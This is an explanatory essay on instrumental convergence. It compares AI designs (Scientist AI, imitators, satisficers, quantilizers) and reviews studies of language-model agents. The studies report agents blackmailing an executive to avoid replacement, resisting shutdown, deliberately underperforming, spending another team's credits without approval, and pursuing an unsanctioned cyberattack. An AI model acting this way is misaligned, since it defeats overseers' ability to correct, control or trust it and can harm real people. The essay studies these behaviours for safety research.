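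Nobody has measured R or C. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The case for a small C is that training doesn't reward coordinating such errors. This is convincing if errors arise independently, but one planning routine inside the network could coordinate many of them, and the Sokoban experiment showed that training can produce planning that nobody programmed. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a routine would have to appear in the system's written explanations or make its answers less accurate, though they accept that a network may contain beliefs it can't put into words. The argument depends heavily on C staying small even if planning helps the network predict.

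An easier way to give a predictor a goal is to ask it what an agent with that goal would do next, have software carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The predictor hasn't changed, but the combined system has a goal, a memory and a way to act. The limit on risk doesn't cover such systems. Bengio and colleagues suggest having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the harm each answer could do and block any answer whose estimated harm exceeds a set level.

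### Systems that copy people

An imitation learner chooses its output by working out what a person would probably do in the same situation. Language models begin this way, by learning to continue text that people wrote. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
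2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. So a system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.
5. So it probably won't cause human extinction.

Most of their paper replies to objections that some part of the imitator might pursue a goal of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that good prediction may require a part that decides what to think about next. Its goal would be accurate prediction, and gaining control of the world and its computers could help with that.

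Cohen and Hutter point out that predicting a person's next action is a very short-term goal. They also doubt that the part of an imitator that makes choices while computing a prediction would connect those choices with the outside world. The choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction is ready, so a model of that computation explains all their observed effects. A model in which the same choices change a physical computer on Earth would be more complicated and no more useful. The imitator could therefore have detailed information about people while its model of its own actions is as narrow as a chess engine's.

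Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate people making plans must contain a planner, which might find that its best plan is to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system can work out a plan without carrying it out. If the imitator simulates a manager who decides to order computers, the simulation sends no emails and spends no money. If developers connected the imitator to a real email account, it would send the emails that the manager would send, which are unlikely to end humanity.

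A third objection is that a hidden agent might imitate people perfectly during training, so that training doesn't change its goals, and then pursue those goals later. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent's only useful job in training would be to approve the output of the part that did the imitating. A part that approved everything would work just as well, so training would tend to replace the agent or put it to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

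Michael Cohen also co-wrote the 2025 paper on Scientist AI, which presents imitation as much riskier. Bengio and colleagues argue that people are agents, so a system that learns from their writing will absorb their goals and methods, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. It may do so even if it never works out why these methods are useful. The text it is given can also lead it to imitate a particular type of person, possibly an unkind one.

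The two papers mostly agree, because an imitator can do a lot of harm without ending humanity. If an employee would delete records to avoid being fired, a system that imitates the employee well would delete them too. It is harder to say what happens at scale. The 2025 paper notes that AI systems can work very fast, run as millions of copies and share information much more quickly than people can. Each copy might do only what an ambitious person would do, yet together they might gain more power than any person ever has. Premise 1 doesn't rule this out, because it is a fact about human beings, who have never had those advantages.

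Imitation also has a commercial drawback. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation to produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. Developers who want greater abilities can reward the system for its results, but this gives it a reason to prefer some outcomes to others.

### Goals with a limit

An agent with a goal that it can easily finish may still try to use all the matter it can reach. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an agent that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The agent will turn all reachable matter into pink cars, rather than paint just one, if doing so makes it even slightly more likely that at least one is pink.

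The cap fails because it limits utility, while the agent maximises expected utility, which here is the probability of success. The agent can keep trying to raise that probability, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. The cap may even make things worse, because once success is nearly certain the agent has nothing else to use its resources for.

Designers could also give the goal a deadline, such as noon today. As with the delivery robot, this removes the reason for projects that would only help after the deadline, but an hour may be enough time for software to copy itself to other machines. The protection is also lost if somebody postpones the deadline.

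A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility above some threshold, such as 0.95. If its goal is to paint a car pink, it can stop after painting one. But it could also accept a plan to fill the world with pink cars, because that plan might have a 0.99999999 chance of success, which is also above 0.95. Arbital adds that if the satisficer can rewrite itself, turning itself into a maximiser is probably an acceptable plan too.

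Commenters on the post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* debated this possibility. One replied that a satisficer would be indifferent between two plans that both meet its threshold, so it would need some way to break the tie. Another was more worried about a satisficer building a maximising helper, which is often a simple way to get a job done. The helper might carry on after the satisficer has met its threshold. A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends a lot on the order in which it considers plans. If it takes the first acceptable plan and the ordinary ones come first, it may never consider the alarming ones.

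### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that stays close to ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, which she calls a quantilizer:

1. Start with a list of actions and the probability that a person would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep only the best tenth, measured by probability.
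4. Pick one of these at random, with the likelier actions still likelier.

Suppose an agent has to make money on the stock market, and a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The most profitable plan would also crash the market and do $1 million of damage to other people. The agent's utility function ignores this damage. The other plans do no damage.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a crash | Expected damage |
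|---|---|---|
| Copies the trader | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Picks from the top 10 per cent | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Picks from the top 1 per cent | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| Takes the best plan | Certain | $1,000,000 |

Choosing from the top tenth can't make any plan more than ten times as likely as it was for the trader. The expected damage is therefore at most ten times the trader's, even if nobody knows in advance which plans are harmful. Actions that people almost never take, such as seizing control of the world's resources, remain very unlikely. The same limit gives the quantilizer some protection against building a maximiser, which may be a good way to meet a satisficer's threshold but isn't something the trader would normally do.

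The protection weakens when the agent makes many choices. Suppose a harmful scheme has three steps, and a person who reaches any step has a 1 in 100 chance of taking it. The person would complete the scheme once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses separately at each step could raise each chance to 1 in 10, and so complete the scheme once in a thousand attempts. MIRI says standard quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

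Random choice alone doesn't keep a quantilizer away from power. Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking results apply to a quantilizer that starts by treating every outcome as equally likely, so the safety has to come from starting with the actions people ordinarily take.

Developers do something similar when they reward a language model for results but penalise it for moving too far from a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this can fail with an advanced planner. A very open-minded imitator gives some probability to actions that the people it learned from would never take, and the planner can exploit this. The paper's theoretical solution is a more pessimistic imitator. A planner that stays close enough to this imitator should not do anything that the people imitated never try to do. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an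 imitator. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter likewise calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

The table compares these designs, assuming that each works as intended.

| Design | Does it prefer some results? | Does its model cover the machine and its operators? | Does it have reason to go to extremes? | What could supply what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | No | No | A broader model and a goal beyond one game |
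| Omohundro's chess robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing is missing |
| Scientist AI | No | Yes | No | Software that asks what an agent would do and then does it |
| Imitator of people | Only as the people it copies do | Yes, if its examples cover them | Only as far as those people would go | Rewards for results |
| Maximiser with a capped goal | Yes | Possibly | Yes, for tiny gains in certainty | A broader model, if it lacks one |
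| Maximiser with a short deadline | Yes | Possibly | Only if it pays off in time | A later deadline |
| Satisficer | Yes | Possibly | No, but it may do so anyway | A maximising helper |
| Quantilizer | Yes | Possibly | Rarely | A bad list of actions, or many separate choices |

### People, animals and companies

Omohundro extends his argument to living things, but some of them protect themselves without meeting these conditions. A bacterium has no model of its own death, yet it swims away from poison because its ancestors survived by doing so. Natural selection can therefore produce self-preservation without reasoning, so the bacterium is poor evidence for what reasoning alone would lead a machine to do.

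People meet the conditions because they make long-term plans, know that they can die and understand what money is for. Most still don't try to take over the world, partly because they care about other things and partly because they have rivals of similar strength. Omohundro also emphasises the law. He says his chess robot would behave like a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", and cites estimates that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population but 20 per cent of prisoners. Laws and their enforcement usually stop such people from doing harm, so he recommends a similar system for machines, along with cooperative goals.

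His figures suggest that goals matter a great deal. Sociopaths live under the same laws as everyone else but are five times as common in prison as in the general population. The threat of punishment is less effective at deterring people who don't care about others, and a machine with only a chess goal would give other people's interests even less weight.

A company is closer to Omohundro's robot than most people are. It can outlive its founders, buy its competitors and spend money to change the laws that restrict it. Courts, regulators and rivals limit what it can do, and so do its own employees, who can refuse an order or report it. Replacing those employees with copies of one AI system could remove that last limit.

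Convergent instrumental goals can also make punishment more effective. A fine deters a company because the company needs money for nearly everything it does. Omohundro suggests that criminal machines might similarly agree to add respect for the law to their utility functions to avoid being locked up. But a machine would have no reason to agree if it expected to escape or to defeat law enforcement.

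## Evidence from language models

A language-model agent can use tools, such as email or a command line, to pursue a goal someone gives it in ordinary words. The arguments for instrumental convergence could therefore apply to it. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether such agents protect themselves or break rules to get resources.

Language models sometimes pursue convergent instrumental goals in tests, but it is harder to say why. The agent may have reasoned from its goal to a useful means, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. It may also be copying stories about dangerous AI, or doing its best with unclear instructions. Training may have made it too reluctant to leave a task unfinished. Some test scenarios are so contrived that the agent's behaviour in them may be a poor guide to ordinary use. The most useful experiments change one feature of a test and keep everything else the same.

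### Blackmail and stories about AI

The best-known result comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who told models they were handling email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to have the AI replaced and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose him. Anthropic's announcement *Teaching Claude why* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

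Some of the models' written reasoning follows Bostrom's argument closely. One model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to serve them, and that it therefore had to act.

But the researchers also ran a version with no assigned goal, in which the emails said that the replacement would share the current system's priorities. An agent that cared only about those priorities would have had little reason to resist. Most models still used blackmail. Some expressed doubt about the replacement, and others asserted that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning about what was good for the company.

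In Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misbehavior mostly to imitation. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mainly of conversations in which it had no tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI in such a story would. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI wasn't called Claude, although the name doesn't affect which actions would help the AI.

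Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced its blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't written to address blackmail. This result is less decisive than the one from changing the name, because the stories may also have changed what the model values. After a different kind of ethical training, a model listed blackmail as an option but rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, much as Thorstad recognises a useful means in the case of his bank and declines to use it.

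Imitation and instrumental reasoning can also work together. A model playing a ruthless AI has to work out what would serve that character's goals, and the blackmail is just as real to the person who receives it. Whether the model is imitating a character matters more for prevention, because developers can try to change a character that comes from the training text.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in the opposite direction. The researchers trained a model on short answers explaining why its continued operation mattered, for example because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. In a later test, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. It went on recommending that the university keep it available, even though the user had repeatedly asked for a short incident note and not a pitch. The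 experiment shows that example answers can teach a model to argue for its own survival, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving the model a personal stake, because the comparison answers also recommended keeping the model running.

Models sometimes protect other models too. According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing, since people try to protect those they care about. An agent that considered only its own task would often have no reason to protect another model.

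### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems.

A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 attempts under each set of conditions:

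| What the model was told, or when the shutdown came | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model had finished the maths | 100% |

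The DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early or save the results, so the first two rows do not show how often the model sabotaged the shutdown. The team concluded that the model had been unsure which instruction took priority. When the priorities were clear, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model also complied every time. Palisade's clarified instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it, but the team found that its own wording worked better.

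In an online discussion, one critic objected that instrumental convergence never required a survival instinct. The critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning from a goal to a means, and that telling it shutdown takes priority gives it a different goal, so its behaviour should change. A member of the team replied that this would be good news, because if developers can set a model's priorities in plain words, they can tell it not to pursue harmful means. He was more worried about goals that a model carries from one situation to another regardless of its instructions.

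In the last row of the table, the maths is already done, so a shutdown would no longer stop the model from doing anything it was asked to do. Full compliance there is evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, and against the idea that the model was copying an AI with such a desire. But it fits both views of the earlier resistance, that the model was confused about the instructions and that it understood shutdown would prevent it from finishing.

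### When breaking a rule is useful

One approach is to vary how useful an action is while keeping the instructions about it the same. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this with ten models and seven computing tasks. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on a budget that is too small. It can reduce its use and request more money, or it can take a shortcut and use another team's credits without approval. Other shortcuts give the agent more computing time or postpone a shutdown. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it.

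Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the conditions:

| Conditions | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that usefulness matters. The agents had permission in both, so neither unclear rules nor a general habit of acting like a rogue AI can easily explain the difference. The numbers are small, though, at 17 runs against 1. Describing the task as critical made no difference to the rate, and adding an existential threat made almost none. If the agents had been acting out a story about survival, these changes should have affected the rate more.

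Persistence explains much of the pattern in the other two rows. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed by reading the transcripts, the model tried the official route first. When that route failed in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, agents facing a blocked route took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They took it in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem, and a reminder of the policy worked equally well.

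Persistence is compatible with instrumental reasoning. An agent may care too much about finishing a task because training rewarded that, and then choose a means because it helps complete the task. But an agent that breaks a rule only when it gets stuck is much less worrying than one that gathers resources in case they prove useful later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no good evidence of coherent planning against users.

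CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* describes similar behaviour in research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where nearly every model tested cheated or cut corners. A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents in an AISI cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI later published an analysis of why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned attack. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters for the test. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches.

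This incident also involved a blocked route, but it affected real people, so it is evidence against the view that models misbehave only in fictional scenarios. Because the conditions were so permissive, it is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

### Decisions about the agent itself

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preservation more directly, with 15 models and 142 scenarios. In a typical scenario, a simulated person raises a problem, and the agent discovers that solving it would get the agent shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. For example, solving the problem may require a hospital pharmacy agent to report a fault in its own dose checks.

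Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, and in 70 per cent of those the necessary step never happened. They resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69 per cent of those runs. Requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle for resistance.

Their definition is broad, including both protesting before complying and handing the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back. The researchers count this as delay because the person had already delegated the choice, though they accept that it can be reasonable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar rate, 64 per cent, and blocked the outcome in nearly nine out of ten of those cases.

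Twelve of the scenarios also had versions that lowered one pressure at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it resisted and the step never happened fell from 24 to 12 per cent. Runs in which it cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while those in which it cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the runs in which it cited the task and left those in which it cited its own fate unchanged. These changes are what one would expect if the stated reasons were at least partly genuine, though a stated reason may not be the real one.

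Pairs of nearly identical scenarios give clearer evidence:

- Agents deliberately underperformed on a test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence.
- A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 54 per cent when its memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.
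- Agents resisted a cost cut in 51 per cent of runs when it would remove the agent, and in 64 per cent when it would remove an ordinary tool.

In the first pair, a threat to the agent changed what it did. In the second, most of the resistance seems to have been for the clinic's benefit. In the third, a rate of 51 per cent would look like strong evidence of self-preservation without the comparison, but the agents were at least as protective of the tool as of themselves. None of these pairs rules out imitation, because an AI in a story would also try to avoid deletion.

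Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. Given the same scores, each model answered once as the installed system and once as its proposed replacement. A biased model would reject the upgrade in the first role, perhaps citing the disruption, and recommend it in the second. Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5 per cent.

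When models also judged as outsiders, their verdicts generally agreed with those they gave as the proposed replacement, so most of the bias came from the role of the installed system.

More reasoning reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reversed its verdict in 69.8 per cent of scenarios with little reasoning and 37.9 per cent with a lot. This counts against the view that models arrive at self-preservation by reasoning about what serves their goals, because more reasoning should then have increased the bias. It seems more likely that the model was arguing for whichever side it had been assigned. However, longer reasoning may also make a model more likely to detect that it is being tested and adjust its answers.

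Migliarini and colleagues are more worried. One Qwen model without extended reasoning still showed the bias in 32.1 per cent of scenarios after being explicitly told to accept replacement, and they conclude that self-preservation competes with instructions. But the version of the same model that reasons before answering showed it in only 3.2 per cent, so the first model may have just been worse at applying the instruction.

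A low score isn't always a sign of good judgement. In a version with real products and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some that did worse on those tests.

Artificial scenarios don't necessarily exaggerate the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite the blackmail study, in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being evaluated. In their own scenarios, telling agents that they were being evaluated lowered the rate only from 68 to 60 per cent.

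### Changes during training and between generations

If rewarding models for results teaches them to value power and survival, they should show these values more often as that training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tests this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts, from a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. The prompts cover subjects such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model then judged whether each answer expressed convergent reasoning.

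The rate was 25 per cent before the model was trained on preferred responses and 38 per cent afterwards. It reached 46 per cent early in the later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent over the same two stages.

The final fall is evidence against a simple link between reinforcement learning and convergent behaviour. The peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at that stage. The test also measured only what the model wrote, so it did not cover the model's actions with tools. A model trained on short maths and programming problems may never have been in a situation where staying in operation would increase its reward, so training on long projects might have a different effect.

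Comparisons between generations don't show a steady trend:

- **Claude.** Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in its tests. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, which makes their results less informative, but Opus 4.5 had not and also scored zero.
- **GPT.** In the test with swapped roles, the rate rose from 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2.
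- **Gemini.** In the SurvAIval scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 64 per cent, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4 per cent.

Models of the same generation can differ just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates in SurvAIval, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. Ability alone therefore explains little of the variation, and the details of training probably explain much more.

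Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas, reduced the rate about as much.

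A model that scores well on average can still fail in rare cases. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated assessment, about as much as Claude Opus 4.8. But Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack in AISI's cybersecurity test.

### How far the evidence extends

Language-model agents can recognise that an action would help them finish a task, and some will then take it against instructions, so the thesis applies to them in a limited sense. But convergence is a claim about many different goals, and the evidence that agents behave this way across many goals is much weaker. Three of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* accounted for 85 per cent of the shortcuts taken against instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none, although the shortcuts would have been just as useful to them.

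There is even less evidence of the more extreme behaviour that Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that AISI had not yet seen models spontaneously try to copy themselves. AISI also found no confirmed sabotage when it tested four models as coding assistants on safety research.

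Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They asked whether each study measured the property it was supposed to measure, covered all of that property, and applied outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last point. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the newest systems and most of the controlled comparisons described here.

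Uuk and colleagues add that weak evidence doesn't refute the theoretical arguments, because the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. That is fair, but it also means that current models can't provide much support for those arguments. A better test would give the same agent many unrelated goals in the same setting, and vary whether staying in operation or gaining resources helps with each. If the agent pursued those means across most of the goals, and stopped when they no longer helped, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence than a high rate of blackmail in a single scenario.

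## Predicting actions, outcomes and goals

People can often predict one thing about a system and not another. This matters for language models, which people test partly to predict what they will do later, because a predictable system may seem safe. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains, but they knew it would try to win. They also knew that, barring a bug, it would never make an illegal move, because the program chose only among legal ones.

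The table makes the same predictions about Deep Blue and about Omohundro's imaginary chess robot.

| What people might predict | Deep Blue | Omohundro's chess robot |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Nobody could reliably name its next move | Nobody could say how it would avoid the plug |
| Outcome | It would beat nearly everyone | It would probably stay switched on |
| Goal | To win the game | To win as many games as possible |
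| A limit it won't cross | It would never make an illegal move | None that protects people |

### Why Deep Blue's moves were hard to predict

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. The same problem arises with chess programs:

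1. Suppose someone could predict every move Deep Blue would make.
2. In any position, that person could work out what Deep Blue would play, and then play it.
3. So that person could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any subject too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. "Vingean uncertainty" is the resulting state of mind. As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

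A person can predict the end of a chess game better than the moves that lead to it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

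Suppose that on each turn she gives a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that really would lose the game. RandomBlue's chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one is:

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

Deep Blue is unlikely to play a move that its opponent considers a blunder. If it does, it has probably found an idea she missed, so the surprise is bad news for her, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is good news. Her forecasts of single moves don't include this difference, because she can't calculate every line of play to its end.

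*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a passenger whose friend drives him to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To make that prediction, he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the city. People may have good evidence of a trained network's ability and knowledge but be unsure of its goal. If they are wrong about the goal, they will probably predict the wrong outcome, however capable the network is.

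A commenter on the essay replied that a thermostat shows the same pattern. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. So a predictable outcome with unpredictable steps is a sign that something corrects for disturbances, which doesn't take much intelligence.

### Ways around the argument

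Arbital adds that the programmers lost the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". People can predict a chess engine's moves much better with a machine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The networks learned to predict these estimates from the position alone. A network could then play chess by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance, without looking ahead.

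A small network chose the same move as Stockfish in about 63 per cent of test positions. The largest network played at grandmaster level in fast games against people. In a tournament between programs, it had a rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish. By the usual rating formula, a player rated that far below its opponent should score about 9 per cent of the points.

These results fit Vinge's argument, because the networks that predicted better also tended to play better. But a weak player could still guess many of Stockfish's moves by using such a network.

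The networks sometimes failed to win completely winning positions. When several moves each had a predicted chance of winning close to 100 per cent, a network could start one winning plan, switch to another on its next turn, and end up with a draw or even a loss. Similarly, a forecaster could be almost right about every action and still be wrong about the result.

Vinge's argument doesn't apply to games that people can play perfectly. For example, anyone who knows the basic strategies of noughts and crosses can force a draw against any machine. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes, however, that every game computer is also part of the real world. If a program could turn its circuits into a radio and get onto the internet, it might pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The simplicity of the game makes a program predictable only if the program can't act outside the game.

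Another way to predict a program is to run it in advance. A reader of Arbital's article suggested that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and doubted that Deep Blue is better at chess than people rather than just faster. Suppose an engine examines 100 million positions per second. A person who checked one position per second without sleeping would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its search. That person would also be playing as well as the engine, so the example is consistent with Vinge's argument. It shows that people can't predict the moves with much less work than the engine does.

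A second computer could do the work quickly, but it would need exactly the same inputs, and nobody knows in advance every email or web page an agent will come across.

Language models may give different answers to the same input because they normally choose each word partly at random. Developers can turn this randomness off, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the answers can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. A computer may calculate (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together, which can change the order of addition, and the small differences can lead to a different word. Engineers can fix this by keeping the order the same however many requests arrive.

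### Whether more capable systems have more predictable outcomes

The claim that outcomes become more predictable as ability increases rests on the assumption that a system keeps working effectively towards its goal. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent with longer reasoning, which seems to count against this assumption.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but their systematic error fell faster than their random error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over a long series of steps. An observer could therefore correctly identify such a network's objective and still be unsure where it will end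 up.

However, errors can be mostly random without making outcomes hard to predict. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post criticising the study, objects that its technical definition of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Suppose an agent completes a task in 99 out of 100 attempts and fails at random in the other. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0:

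Bias² = (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001

Variance = 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

Variance makes up 99 per cent of the agent's error, so the agent is almost completely incoherent by this measure, even though anyone can predict with 99 per cent confidence that it will succeed.

Even one failure in a hundred matters if it could do serious damage. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to the same question removed most of the random error. They point out that this is impractical for agents that act in the world, because they usually can't go back and try again.

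### Instrumental convergence as a prediction

Bostrom's three routes to predicting a superintelligent agent use different information:

- **Design competence.** If designers can reliably give an agent the goal they intend, people can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** A digital mind copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.
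- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** People who know almost nothing about an agent's final goal can still predict that it will pursue means that serve most goals.

Design competence is an unreliable basis for predicting what today's language models will do, because developers can only train a model towards a goal and can't write the goal in directly. Something like inheritance may help, since the models learn from human writing, but that writing describes blackmailers as well as honest employees. Convergent instrumental reasons get so much attention partly because these other two ways of predicting behaviour are weak.

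Arbital illustrates the third route with a giant alien machine. People who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for.

We can't predict the specific actions an agent will take from convergent reasons, and Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might even exploit physical phenomena that nobody has discovered.

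Saying that a robot is predictable does not answer the concern, because instrumental convergence is itself a prediction about behaviour, such as that a machine will resist shutdown. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure that the chess robot will avoid being unplugged can predict it better than a colleague who has no idea, and has more reason to worry.

The prediction helps the engineer only if it comes early enough to do something about the robot.

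### The objection that superintelligence is unpredictable

Other critics think that superintelligent systems would be too unpredictable for anyone to say what they would do, including whether they would seek resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reply that this confuses plans with outcomes. Someone who plays a very powerful chess program can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win. They argue that Omohundro's claims are about outcomes, because "acquire resources" covers a huge number of possible plans, just as "win the game" covers a huge number of final positions.

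This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can know anything about a more intelligent system. But the comparison with chess makes Omohundro's prediction look easier than it is, because we know a chess program's goal, and his prediction has to hold for systems whose goals are unknown. Gallow's and Tarsney's results show how much the prediction depends on assumptions about those goals.

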